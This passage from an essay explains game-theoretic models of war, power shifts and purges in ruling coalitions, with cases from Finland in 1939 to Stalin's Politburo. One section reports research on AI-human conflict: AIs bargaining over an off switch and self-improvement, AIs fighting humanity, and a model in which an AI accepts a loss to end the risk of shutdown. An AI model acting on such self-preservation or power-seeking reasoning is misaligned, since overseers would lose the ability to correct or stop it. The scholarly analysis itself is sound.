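Sometimes the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands that he apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. War followed. But Powell describes a later result of Fearon's that makes such wars harder to explain. If each small concession changes the chances of winning a war only slightly, the weaker side concedes bit by bit and the two never fight. In Powell's version, where fighting destroys part of the prize, a concession is sure to cause war only if it sharply raises the other side's chance of winning. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, that chance must rise by at least 25 percentage points.

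Some prizes, such as a throne, can't be split. A dispute over the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon thought that indivisibility explains few wars, because rivals can usually add payments, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. Powell argues that it isn't a separate cause. If one side would win a war for the throne with probability 0.8, both would prefer a lottery with the same odds, because it avoids the damage of fighting. The problem is that the loser can still fight after the draw. Supreme political office is also hard to divide, but parties can take turns holding it, as long as each leaves when its turn ends.

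Powell adds a cause of war unrelated to dividing the prize. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may prefer to fight one war that removes the need for it. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". This is a standing weakness of a balance-of-power order, because the more its members must spend to keep the balance, the less their shares under peace are worth.

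### Does an equal balance keep the peace?

Scholars have long disagreed about which distribution of power is safest. One school holds that parity brings peace because it limits what each state can demand. The other favours preponderance, where one state is much stronger, because the weaker state would be foolish to fight and the stronger one doesn't need to. Both schools identify a real effect. As a state weakens, it becomes more willing to accept any given demand, but its rival also demands more.

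Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) uses a model to weigh the two effects. Two states take turns proposing how to divide a territory. Each can accept the other's proposal, reject it and make a new one, or attack. They agree on the odds of victory, but neither knows the other's cost of fighting. At most one of them can prefer war to the current division. The satisfied state must decide how much to offer this rival. A larger offer gives up more territory, but a smaller one carries a greater risk of war.

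Let h be the fraction of the territory that A already holds and p its chance of winning. Suppose each side thinks the other's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to the value of the whole territory. The probability of war is then

**|p − h| − |p − h|²**

until the gap between p and h reaches one half, after which it stays at 25 percent.

| A's chance of winning | War, if A holds half | War, if A holds two thirds |
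|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 14% |
| 67% | 14% | 0% |
| 90% | 24% | 18% |

War is least likely when the states already divide the benefits as force would divide them, because neither can then gain enough by fighting to outweigh its losses. An equal balance of power is therefore safest only if the benefits are also split equally, and an unequal one is safe if the stronger state already has a matching share. The percentages depend on the assumption about losses from fighting, but Powell shows that war is still least likely when benefits match power, for any states that are risk-neutral or risk-averse.

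The model may explain why statistical studies contradicted each other. Some found parity safer, some found preponderance safer, one found that the answer changed between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and others found no relation. Powell points out that these studies generally didn't account for how the benefits were divided. He had no good way to measure that division either, so he didn't test his explanation.

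If the model is right, an order that gives equal shares to unequal agents is fragile unless the strongest one values equality or would lose a great deal by fighting. Regular renegotiation could keep shares in line with strength, but in the two-period example A attacks because it expects this renegotiation. Powell's 1996 model holds power fixed, so it leaves out this danger. It also has only two states, so nobody can form a coalition against the stronger one.

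### Would people and AIs reach a deal?

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between AIs and humanity. He considers AIs that can reason strategically, have goals that conflict with ours, and are about as powerful as we are. He leaves out much stronger systems because bargaining models don't apply when one side loses almost nothing by fighting, as when people step on ant-hills.

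Goldstein expects both sides to find it hard to estimate who would win. Nobody can convert a benchmark score into a probability of victory, and there would be no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Developers also have little insight into how a trained system will pursue its goals. Uncertainty alone needn't cause a war, since the two sides could be uncertain in the same way. But AIs may analyse the evidence differently from people, and many people may never consider that they have to bargain with an AI, which in effect would put their estimate of humanity's chance of winning at 100 percent.

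Goldstein also expects large power shifts. More data and computing power make AIs more capable, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AIs can help to build better AIs. In the two-period example, humanity would be A, strong today but about to weaken. Humans and AIs would likely negotiate over an off switch and an AI's right to improve itself, which are themselves sources of power. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right would produce a limited power shift. This seems too pessimistic, since limited shifts are the easiest for rivals to bargain over. His argument is stronger for an off switch, which is closer to all or nothing, and for capabilities that jump without warning.

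Goldstein adds that a war between people and AIs would be hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes stopped at a coastline or spared each other's civilians, because each could guess where the other would stop and both had similar things to lose. AIs may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may be inside human cities. He suggests making the two sides' situations more alike, for example by giving AIs their own state somewhere like Antarctica. He also proposes better measurement of AI capabilities, a cap on their growth and a place for AIs in democratic institutions.

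In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Jesse Clifton asks whether artificial general intelligences (AGIs) would be capable enough to overcome these failures. The essay is part of a sequence from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. An AGI might let a rival inspect copies of it until the rival was satisfied about its intentions. If one had a weakness to hide, copies of both could inspect each other in isolation and report only what the bargain required. Two AGIs might also make a treaty binding by building a successor whose goal is to carry out the treaty.

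But Clifton allows that capable agents may still fight. Agents that stop to build more transparent successors may fall behind their rivals, and the ability to start a destructive war may come well before the ability to prevent one. A complex civilisation's willingness to fight may also be impossible to summarise in a form that others can check.

Goldstein and Clifton largely agree on timing, since Clifton's remedies require great capability and Goldstein's warning concerns systems that may not have it yet. They differ more over whether AIs have to be opaque. Goldstein takes opacity as a reason to expect war, whereas Clifton considers how a capable AI might remove it. Whether an AI is opaque probably depends on who is inspecting it. Two similar AIs might learn to interpret each other's copies, but people would find a copy as hard to interpret as the original and couldn't offer copies of themselves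 in return. Clifton's remedies therefore make a better case for peace among AIs than for peace between AIs and people, unless people also get reliable verification tools.

An imperfect promise can prevent a war. In the two-period example, suppose B promises A all of today's prize and 0.45 of tomorrow's. If B breaks its word, A gets 0.1 tomorrow. A prefers this deal to attacking if it thinks B is more than about 57 percent likely to keep the promise. Keeping it leaves B with 0.55, which is better than the 0.5 it expects from war. To predict war, Goldstein needs to show that promises between people and AIs will be too weak for the size of the power shift, which is a stronger claim than saying they will be imperfect. His case is easier if the rewards of victory last, because a promise then has to cover more of the future.

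*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about states. It considers how the United States could reassure adversaries who fear that powerful AI will give it a decisive advantage. Reassuring them would be difficult if they were very confident that the United States would gain this advantage and use it to trample them. If they were unsure, restraint mechanisms might be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war.

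Clifton also considers agents that don't mind the costs of conflict. A spiteful agent counts its rival's losses as gains, which offsets some of its own costs and narrows the bargaining range. Training could produce such agents by accident. If developers select the AIs that score highest relative to their opponents, an AI can succeed by harming the others as well as by doing better itself.

Stronger commitments can even cause wars, a danger that Goldstein's analysis doesn't cover. In the first dispute, where the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9, suppose two flexible sides would settle on 0.8 for A. Before talks begin, A can commit to accepting nothing below 0.85, and B can commit to conceding nothing above 0.75. A flexible side will yield to a committed one, so A gains 0.05 by committing if B is flexible. If B has also committed, they fight, and A gets 0.7 instead of the 0.75 it would have got by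 staying flexible. The same gains and losses apply to B. Each side does better to commit if it thinks the other is probably flexible, and if both think so, they go to war over a prize they could have divided.

Inspecting each other wouldn't solve this if both had to commit first. Clifton suggests that agents attach a fallback to each commitment, so that if their demands are incompatible, they try a second bargaining procedure before they fight. Any fallback that gave A between 0.7 and 0.9 would leave both sides better off than war. A fallback might also tempt each side to demand more at the start, since a clash would do less harm.

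## Does caring about the distant future favour peace or a bid for permanent control?

Rivals who expect to deal with each other for years have a further reason to keep a bargain, because the victim of a betrayal can retaliate later. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this idea famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). The shadow of the future is the weight agents give to later payoffs, and on the familiar account a longer shadow makes cooperation easier.

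Suppose two lords each earn 4 a year from their land and spend 1 on guards, leaving each with 3. A lord who raids his neighbour gets 5 that year, but the neighbour raids back every year afterwards and both then get only 1. If a lord values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, keeping the peace is worth 3 / (1 − δ) and raiding is worth 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Peace is better if δ is above 0.5.

The folk theorem in game theory generalises this. Roughly, if players repeat a game with no known end and are patient enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as each player does better under it than when all the others punish him. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible among patient players but doesn't guarantee it. The economist Stergios Skaperdas makes this point in *Bargaining versus Fighting* (2006), and adds that such strategies require a degree of trust that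 armed enemies would find hard to maintain.

The argument also assumes that the victim survives to retaliate. Suppose a lord can launch an all-out attack that is equally likely to destroy him or his rival for good. He expects 2 in the year of the fighting. After that, the survivor owns both estates and needs no guards, so he earns 8 a year, and an even chance of that is worth 4 a year. Attacking is worth 2 + 4δ / (1 − δ), which is more than peace if δ is above 0.5. Any lord patient enough to give up raiding would therefore prefer a war of elimination to peace.

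### Guns, butter and a second period

*Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) models this incentive. Two equal sides divide their resources between making arms and producing useful output. Arms produce nothing, but they determine each side's chance of winning a war. After arming, the sides either split their combined output or fight over it. A war leaves only a fraction φ of the output, and the winner takes it.

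If there is only one period, both sides prefer to settle, because war is wasteful. They still spend resources on guns, which determine how good a deal each can demand. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this kind of settlement "armed peace".

In the two-period version, what a side gets today becomes its resources for tomorrow. The number γ measures how strongly today's payoff feeds tomorrow's resources (it isn't the discount factor that Saklakov's model writes with the same letter). A side that loses a war in the first period is gone, so the winner needs no guns in the second. Both sides prefer war if

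**φ(1 + γ) > 1 + γ / (1 + φ)**

Each term is measured in units of half of today's butter. The left side is the expected value of war, which gives a side an even chance of taking what survives and then using all the resources that grow from it. On the right, the 1 is the half of today's butter that a side is certain to get under peace. That half becomes γ units of resources tomorrow, but the side must then spend a fraction φ / (1 + φ) of them on guns, which leaves γ / (1 + φ).

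For example, suppose today's output is 100, γ is 1 and a war would destroy a fifth of the output. Under peace, each side gets 50 today. Tomorrow it gets another 50 but spends about 22 of that on guns, so its total is about 78. The winner of a war gets 80 today and 80 tomorrow. Each side has an even chance of winning that 160, so war is worth 80 to each. Both sides therefore choose war, although it destroys 20 today and leaves less for tomorrow. If a war would destroy 30 percent of the output instead, war would be worth 70 to each side and peace about 79.

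At γ = 1, the two sides fight if war destroys less than about 22 percent of output. At γ = 3, the threshold is about 31 percent, and it approaches 38 percent as γ grows without limit. If γ is 0, there is effectively no second period and they never fight.

The winner's saving on future arms explains the whole result. If neither side had to buy guns in the second period, peace would be worth 1 + γ and war would be worth φ(1 + γ), so war would always be worse. In this model, the two sides fight because peace would require them to keep paying for protection against each other, not because either is bluffing or expects to decline if peace continues.

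### When the rivalry has no fixed end

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, extend the argument to rivals who contest a prize worth Y in every period. The two sides pay e_A and e_B for arms each time. A war destroys a fraction 1 − φ of one period's prize, and the winner then gets the whole prize in every later period without arming. The two sides fight if

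**δ > Y(1 − φ) / (e_A + e_B + Y(1 − φ))**

War destroys Y(1 − φ) once but saves e_A + e_B in every later period. The threshold for δ is below 1 whenever arms use any resources, so sufficiently patient rivals always fight. If arms take 5 percent of the prize and a war would destroy a whole period's output, rivals fight once δ exceeds about 0.95. The patient AI in Saklakov's model makes a similar trade when it accepts a one-time loss to end the risk of shutdown.

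Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model has a 38 percent ceiling because war damage also reduces what the winner can use later. The previous model has no such ceiling because output recovers completely after one period. But lasting damage doesn't guarantee peace. In another of Skaperdas's models, war permanently reduces the prize and both sides choose how much to arm. At δ = 0.9, they fight even if war would destroy 80 percent of the prize.

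That figure is hard to take literally. In the same model, if war would destroy half the prize, each side spends 1.25 times the prize on arms in every period of peace. Real rivals would run out of money or credit. In an earlier paper, *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries* (2005), McBride and Skaperdas acknowledge that such limits might avert some wars, although rebel groups have raised money by selling rights to minerals they didn't yet control. The conclusion that patience can favour war is more credible than the thresholds.

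The 2014 paper also reports an experiment with 72 subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles. Two players could split a 100-point prize, or either could force a random draw for it. Each paid 30 points for "arms", and a draw destroyed 30 points. If the match continued, in each later round players who had split got 20 points each, while the winner of a draw got 100 and the loser got nothing. The model predicts conflict if the chance of another round is above one third.

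| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from a draw | Players choosing a draw | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Most players responded to the incentive, but a third still chose to split when the draw was worth almost twice as much. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some players disliked risk or inequality, or misunderstood the game. The experiment is good evidence that people can recognise when a permanent victory is worth a gamble. It doesn't show how often real rivals are in this position, because the rules guaranteed that the loser would never return.

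Skaperdas finds historical support in the end of the Second World War. The Allies knew how strong Germany and Japan were, and Japan was seeking terms, but the Allies kept fighting despite heavy losses. He argues that they wanted to rule out even a remote chance of a comeback like Germany's after the First World War. This is plausible, but Skaperdas knew of no systematic study comparing the competing explanations for particular wars.

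### Arms limits and attitudes to risk

The motive for war disappears if the rivals can enforce disarmament. With the experiment's numbers, peace without arms would give each side 50 per round instead of 20, and no war could improve on that. Partial limits also help. If the two sides cut their combined arms spending from 60 to 10, they fight only when δ is above 0.75, instead of above one third.

Patience can also favour checks and balances. An institution that makes disarmament safe saves as much as destroying the rival would, 60 per round, without the damage. That saving is worth more to agents who care more about the future, so McBride and Skaperdas expect them to invest more in courts and other bodies that can enforce long-term agreements. But these institutions take time to build, and a patient agent may attack before they are ready.

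Norms for dividing things can reduce arms spending even without an enforcer. Skaperdas compares rules for splitting a prize and finds that both sides arm less when the split depends less on who would win a war. If they always split it equally, guns have no bargaining value, so neither side buys any. But this works only if each side trusts that the other won't demand more once it is stronger.

Both sides in the models are also risk-neutral, which favours war. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, the winner of a war gets less than four times what it would have had under peace. An agent whose utility is the square root of its total payoff (a = 0.5 in the earlier formula) would choose peace over an even chance of winning that, however large γ is. If the rivals spend more than half of output on arms, as in the experiment, this much risk aversion may not be enough to prevent war. Peace in the experiment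 yields 20 per round and victory 100, so a very patient agent with a = 0.5 would still fight, but one with a = 0.4 would not. As before, risk aversion favours peace only if the agent sees peace as the safer option.

Most of these models also assume that war destroys a fixed share of output, however heavily the two sides have armed. *The Costs of Conflict* argues that cooperation is more likely if bigger arsenals do more damage, as they surely do. The models also give both sides the same discount factor. In *Stall Wars*, Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020) show that a difference in patience can itself rule out a settlement. States often keep part of the disputed good during a war, so an impatient state may fight simply to keep its share for longer, even if it will probably lose. War is more likely when the more patient state is powerful but holds the smaller share during the fighting.

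### If the loser can recover, or others remain

Wars rarely eliminate a rival all at once. The 2005 paper therefore includes a version in which a side wins completely only by getting two battles ahead. The sides start equal, and whoever wins the first battle has a 75 percent chance of winning the next. McBride and Skaperdas find that armed peace becomes more likely, because total victory takes longer and costs more.

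Requiring more than one victory for total control can make rivals much less willing to start a war. Suppose the prize is 100, each side's arms cost 30 and each battle destroys 30. If one battle decides everything, equal rivals fight when δ is above one third. If a side must get two victories ahead, they start a war only when δ is above about 0.63, but the threshold drops to 0.4 after someone wins the first battle. Rivals with a δ of 0.5 would therefore not start a war, but they would keep fighting if an accident led to one battle. Requiring more victories never makes peace certain, because total victory is still the only way to stop paying for arms.

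If the loser always survives, the division of power matters more. *A Theory of Power Wars*, by Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, studies conflicts that shift power without eliminating anyone, and finds that the main cause of war is a mismatch between military and political power. Powell similarly finds that war is least likely when benefits match strength.

A third party can remove the reward for victory by forcing the winner to stay armed. If the winner in the two-period model had to spend the same fraction on guns tomorrow as under peace, war would be worth φ(1 + γ / (1 + φ)), which is always less than the value of peace. But the winner might expect to eliminate the third party as well.

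Wiseman (2016), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, examines this possibility for any number of competing firms. Their financial strength rises and falls at random, and a firm that goes bankrupt never returns. Suppose two firms could share a monopoly profit of 100 a year, and whichever is stronger has a 70 percent chance of surviving a price war. If the stronger firm is very patient, it wants about 70 a year to keep the peace. Its rival will want the same when it becomes the stronger one, and they can't both have 70. The stronger firm therefore attacks while it has the advantage. Cornelius Vanderbilt's Union Line fought a price war of this kind in the 1820s, at one point offering steamboat passengers a free trip and a free dinner, until its poorer competitor collapsed.

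Wiseman applies the same reasoning to countries. Powell's analysis suggested that only rapid shifts in power can cause war, but very patient rivals may also fight over the possibility of large shifts that would take many years. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) finds that war is inevitable and spreads quickly if countries whose strength varies in this way are patient enough. Adding more countries has no consistent effect. When countries have limited patience, peace is easier to sustain if they are equally strong or if something preserves their existing inequalities.

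The result has two important exceptions. The first is when rivals produce more together than any survivor could alone. In one of Wiseman's examples, two firms sell different products to different customers, and their joint profit is twice what a monopolist could earn. Each firm already earns as much as it could by destroying the other, so they can keep the peace however patient they are.

The other exception arises when new rivals could keep appearing. An entrant might challenge a single survivor, but it is unlikely to succeed against several established firms that will jointly fight any newcomer. Patient firms can then do better by keeping each other in business, and if one attacks another, the rest can still punish it.

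## Which coalitions hold together when members can eliminate one another?

An alliance strong enough to punish an attacker is also strong enough to turn on one of its own members. If two of three partners eliminate the third, the weaker of the two has no ally left when the stronger one attacks. A weaker partner who foresees this will refuse to take part. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2008) built a theory of ruling groups on this reasoning in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*.

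### Who survives

Each agent in the model has a fixed amount of power that everyone knows. Any group with more than half of the power in the current coalition can expel the rest, who lose everything and never come back. Their power disappears with them. The survivors may then expel more members, and nobody can make a binding promise to spare an ally. When the expulsions stop, the remaining agents divide the resources in proportion to their power. Each agent therefore wants to be in the final group and wants that group to have as little total power as possible, because that makes its own share larger.

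A coalition is stable if it contains no smaller stable group with a majority of its power. Whether a group is stable therefore depends only on smaller groups, starting with a single agent, which is stable because there is nobody left to expel. If a coalition contains several stable majorities, the one with the least total power takes over, because all its members prefer it to any other and together they can impose it. The group left in control once nobody can gain by further eliminations is the ultimate ruling coalition. Unless some powers tie exactly, there is only one. Acemoglu and colleagues also modeled the process as a game of proposals and votes, and proved that it ends with the same group.

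Each agent's number is its power. A coalition of two agents with unequal power is never stable, because the stronger one has a majority of the power by itself. For example, agent 4 expels agent 3 and rules alone.

Agents 3, 4 and 5 form a stable coalition. Any two of them could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker. Agent 3, the weakest, therefore won't help either of the others eliminate a rival, and agent 4 won't help agent 5 eliminate agent 3.

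If agent 10 joins the group, the other three have 12 of the 22 units of power. They expel agent 10, because they will be safe from each other afterwards. Agent 10 needs only one ally for a majority, but no one will join it, because it would outweigh any one or two allies combined and could expel them next.

Sometimes the weakest agent is eliminated instead. With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three weakest agents again have a majority, but agent 7 is stronger than agents 2 and 4 combined and could then eliminate them both. The only stable majority is 4, 7 and 10, where agent 10 has just under half of the coalition's power. These three eliminate agent 2.

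If the strongest agent in the first group of four has power 13 instead of 10, it outweighs the other three combined, so it expels them and rules alone. Except in exact ties, the same rule determines the outcome when a fourth agent of any strength joins agents 3, 4 and 5.

| Power of the fourth agent | Ultimate ruling coalition |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 5 | 3, 4 and the fourth agent |
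| 5 to 12 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| Above 12 | The fourth agent alone |

More power can therefore make an agent worse off. An agent whose power grows steadily must pass through the range from 5 to 12, where the others can expel it and have a reason to.

In that stretch, a strong agent also has much to gain from a rule against expulsion. Under such a rule, agent 10 would keep 45 percent of the resources instead of losing everything. It wants the rule most but isn't strong enough to impose it, and its colleagues do better by expelling it. Agent 3, for example, would get 14 percent under the rule and gets 25 percent without it. Agent 13 is strong enough to impose the rule, but it would get 52 percent with the rule and 100 percent without it.

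### One member too many, or too few

If all the agents have nearly equal power, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are stable, with each size twice the previous one plus one. A pair is unstable because one of the two is always slightly stronger. A trio is stable because the only majorities within it are pairs, which would break up in turn. Groups of four, five and six are unstable because a stable trio can have more than half of their power. In a group of seven, a trio has less than half of the power, and groups of four, five or six would break up in turn, so nobody starts a plot.

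Slight inequalities in power affect which coalitions are stable. If the powers were exactly equal, neither member of a pair could expel the other, so pairs would be stable, trios would not, and the stable sizes would be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A coalition's stability depends on which smaller groups are stable, so a small change in the setting can alter the whole sequence.

A stable coalition usually stays stable when its members' power changes slightly. In a coalition of agents with powers 3, 4 and 5, the strongest could grow to almost 7 without making it unstable. But adding or removing a single member always makes a stable coalition unstable, apart from ties. When a member is added, the old coalition and the newcomer are each stable on their own, so whichever is stronger can expel the other. Removing a member also causes instability, because if the smaller coalition were stable, adding that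 member back would make the original coalition unstable. For example, if one of seven members with nearly equal power dies of natural causes, three of the remaining six expel the other three.

A higher threshold for expulsion doesn't necessarily protect the weak, because it can make a few members safe from each other and remove their reason to protect everyone else. For example, if a group needs more than 60 percent of the power to expel anyone, agents 4 and 5 are safe as a pair, since agent 5 has only 56 percent of their combined power. They therefore expel agent 3, who was safe under simple majority rule.

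### Stalin's Politburo

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the theory with the Politburo, the small committee that ran the Soviet Communist Party. They count 40 people who joined it between 1919 and 1952, and 17 executions that the Politburo itself decided on. They represent it as five agents with powers 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, with Stalin as agent 20. This group is stable because Stalin is just short of a majority, and agent 10 won't join the other three against him, since they would then expel agent 10. If one of the four dies, Stalin has a majority by himself. If Stalin dies, agents 3, 4 and 5 expel agent 10.

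They connect the example to three episodes. The first is the purge that followed the suicides of Mikhail Tomsky and Sergo Ordzhonikidze in the 1930s. Its victims included Vlas Chubar, Stanislav Kosior and Pavel Postyshev, who had themselves voted against their colleagues Nikolai Bukharin and Alexei Rykov in 1937. The second began in 1948, when Andrei Zhdanov died of a heart attack after nine years without an execution in the Politburo. Two of his rivals, Lavrentiy Beria and Georgy Malenkov, took advantage of his death to destroy his associates.

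The third episode is the fall of Beria himself, who is agent 10 in the example. After Stalin died in March 1953, Beria took charge of the police and the security service and looked like the most powerful man in the country. In June his colleagues had him arrested, and by the end of the year he was dead.

The story fits the model, but Acemoglu and colleagues chose the powers after the events. They gave Beria a power of 10 in April 1953 without measuring it. If he had survived as one member of a trio, they could have given him 4.5, and if he had become dictator, 13. The example also implies that Stalin should have ruled alone after Zhdanov's death, but in 1952 his colleagues were still able to block a trial of Vyacheslav Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan. And the men who removed Beria didn't form a lasting coalition. Nikita Khrushchev had pushed Malenkov out as prime minister by 1955, and in 1957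 he removed both Malenkov and Molotov from the leadership.

The Politburo therefore illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence for it. Researchers could test the prediction that one loss sets off further purges by studying many regimes, without assigning a number to anyone's power. Natural deaths like Zhdanov's would be the best cases, since nobody in the ruling group chooses when they happen.

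The premise that rulers must fear their own allies has better evidence. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of the field by Egorov and Sonin (2026), cites political scientist Milan Svolik's estimate that coups deposed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. Egorov and Sonin also warn against treating a game between a few named players as a description of a dictatorship, because dictatorships also consist of organisations and networks.

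### Giving up power to stay in the group

An agent that can be expelled for being too strong might try to become weaker. In a follow-up, *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009), the same three economists found that members of a junta may reduce their own power to stay in the ruling group.

Suppose agent 10 in the earlier example can permanently cut its power to 4.5 before the others act. The weakest stable majority is now 3, 4 and 4.5, so those three expel agent 5, and agent 10 ends up with 39 percent of the resources. A general might do this by handing his regiments to a rival's command or sending them home. But agent 5 has the same incentive and may try to become weaker still. Both also have to convince the others that the change is permanent, because a general who can recall his regiments next month is as dangerous as before.

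The follow-up also found that impatience changes the outcome. In the original model only the final division of resources counts, so agents have no reason to value a temporary gain. Suppose instead that the ruling group divides its income every year. Agent 3 gets 25 percent a year in the trio. If it helps agent 4 expel agent 5, it gets 43 percent for one year and then nothing, because agent 4 expels it next. Given its discount factor δ, it refuses only if

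**δ > 5/12, or about 0.42**

The threshold equals the victim's share of the coalition's power. A large victim leaves more to divide, so expelling one takes less impatience.

Patience therefore keeps this coalition together, whereas it encouraged war between the armed rivals of the previous section, who had a chance of permanent victory. Agent 3 has no such chance. It knows it will lose the next round, and the more it cares about the future, the more that loss matters.

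### States that can lose territory and survive

Governments usually can't vote each other out, but several states can attack another and divide its territory. Long before Acemoglu and colleagues, political scientists asked whether a balance of power protects states from this. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, modelled states that compete for resources and can change sides at any time. He called a system stable if its members survive, even if they fight and lose land, and treated peace as a separate, stricter condition.

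Suppose A has 40 units of resources, B has 35 and C has 25, and a state with more than 50 can defeat all the others together. A and B attack C, which concentrates its defence on B and leaves A unopposed. A absorbs C's land and approaches 50 units. This threatens B's survival, so B changes sides and helps C. C has lost territory but remains independent, because neither attacker could safely let the other absorb all of it. Wagner suggests that the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany may be an example.

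C can do better by giving A ten units at once. A then has exactly half. B and C can match A only together, so neither can risk weakening the other, and nobody attacks. Wagner credits this point to Robert Powell and Emerson Niou, who noticed it independently. The transfer works only if C completes it before B can respond. If B has time to make a counter-offer, B and C both prefer to join forces against A.

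Wagner found that systems of two to five states can be stable, and that in one well-defined sense three is the most stable number. Conflict of interest makes a system more stable because each ally watches what the other takes. He also found that the more stable peaceful distributions are unequal. For example, a division of resources into 50, 35 and 15 is peaceful, whereas each of three equal states would be exposed to an attack by the other two. Powell's later model also allows for peaceful inequality, but only because the stronger state already has a matching share of the benefits. Wagner's system has no separate division of benefits, since resources are both what states want and what they fight with.

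Niou and Ordeshook (1990) start from similar assumptions in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*. Each state wants as much as possible of a single, infinitely divisible resource, which also determines who wins a war. Nothing outside the system enforces agreements. They conclude only that there is at least one possible world in which a balance of power guarantees every state's sovereignty. Their working paper, *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, compares this world to the frictionless planes of physics.

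In a 1989 book, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose distinguish two kinds of stability. A system is stable if no state risks losing its sovereignty. Resources are stable if the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies grow faster than others. A system can have the first kind without the second, in which case states may lose provinces in one crisis after another, but none disappears.

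Sovereignty differs from territory because a state that loses land can still join an alliance. According to the book's theory, a state is safe if it could turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one. In the case of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the theory's answer differs from that of Acemoglu and colleagues. State 2 should survive because it can give state 10 the majority it lacks, but in their analysis the others expelled agent 2.

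The theories disagree because they make different assumptions about power. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, an agent can't give its power away, and that power vanishes if the others expel the agent. A state, however, can give away land. If state 2 gives 1.5 units to state 10, the strongest, state 10 has 11.5 units, exactly half of the total, and the group of four is stable under Acemoglu and colleagues' rule. State 2 loses three quarters of its territory but keeps its sovereignty. Wagner's condition about timing still applies, since states 4 and 7 would like to stop the transfer.

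### Why binding promises can make others less safe

Wagner also found that states' ability to make binding agreements may make a system less stable. The political scientist William Riker had argued in 1962 that the smallest winning coalition will form. This idea was very influential in the study of domestic politics, according to O'Neill (1990) in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*. Wagner objected that Riker's argument assumes coalition agreements are enforceable. With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, for example, the smallest winning coalition is 2 and 10, but agent 2 could join it safely only if something stopped agent 10 from expelling it afterwards.

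If agents can enforce agreements with each other, those left out are in danger. Agents 3 and 4 leave agent 5 alone only because they can't trust each other, so an unbreakable pact between them would ruin agent 5. Clifton's suggestion that capable AIs could bind themselves by treaty should therefore reassure the treaty's parties more than anyone they exclude.

The partition of Poland shows how attackers can overcome their distrust of one another. Russia, Prussia and Austria agreed on how much each would take, so that none would gain too much on the others. They divided the country in stages until, in 1795, they had taken all of it.

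### If power is uncertain or growing

In all these examples, each agent knows exactly who is stronger. This matters most in the trio, where the weaker of two plotters holds back because it is sure to lose the next round. Suppose instead that three near-equals, each with a third of the resources, can't tell which of them is strongest. Two of them could expel the other and then fight, each with an even chance of winning everything. A risk-neutral agent values that chance at half the resources, which is more than its current third, so it joins the plot. Risk aversion can restore the coalition. With the utility function x^a from earlier, an agent prefers its third to an even chance of everything if a is below about 0.63.

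Growth in one member's power can also break a stable coalition. Suppose agent 5 will have power 8 next year, enough to expel agents 3 and 4. Agent 3 will be expelled next year whatever it does, but if it helps agent 4 expel agent 5 now, it gets 43 percent of this year's income instead of 25 percent. Agent 4 gains even more because it will rule alone from next year. The two therefore expel agent 5 immediately, for the same reason that a declining state starts a preventive war.

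A system in which one state has exactly half is even more exposed to growth, since any increase in the leader's share lets it defeat the rest. Ordeshook and colleagues extend their theory to growth, preventive war, the costs of war and geography, and O'Neill notes that they took care to test it on relations among the European powers from 1871 to 1914. In *The Balance of Power* (2001), Horowitz lists growth among the reasons a balance of power can fail, along with military technology that favours attackers, alliances that can't change quickly, and states that dislike conflict too much. Such states might let the leader pass the halfway mark rather than go to war to stop it. Horowitz argues that tests of the theory should focus on how much each of these factors matters. This seems right, since the formal results already show that the mechanism can work under ideal conditions.

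Side payments help only if they affect who can expel whom. Agent 10 could offer agent 5 a fortune to abandon the plot against it, but agent 10 would still be much stronger and could expel agent 5 later. If agent 10 instead gives agent 5 six units of power, the powers become 3, 4, 4 and 11, no stable group has a majority, and all four survive. Agent 10 keeps 18 percent of the resources instead of losing everything. Agent 5 accepts because it gets half, compared with 42 percent if it had joined the plot.

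Defeat is also total in these models, but in practice it often isn't. Egorov and Sonin cite Newson and Trebbi, who argue that "winner-take-all" is a misleading picture of many autocracies, where rival factions typically cannot defeat each other. People outside the inner circle may also prefer to keep their present income and leave the system alone.

Mercy towards losers can make a coalition less stable. In the trio with yearly income, suppose an expelled member keeps a pension worth 10 percent of the total, leaving aside who pays for it. Agent 3 then has less to fear from the second purge, so it is more willing to help with the first and refuses only if δ is above 0.54, compared with 0.42 without the pension. This may be one reason the coalition that removed Beria didn't last, since Malenkov and Molotov lost their posts but kept their lives. But Egorov and Sonin point out that a regime that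 purges its challengers gives its own members more to lose if someone later overthrows it.

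## Why would a ruler create a body that can remove him?

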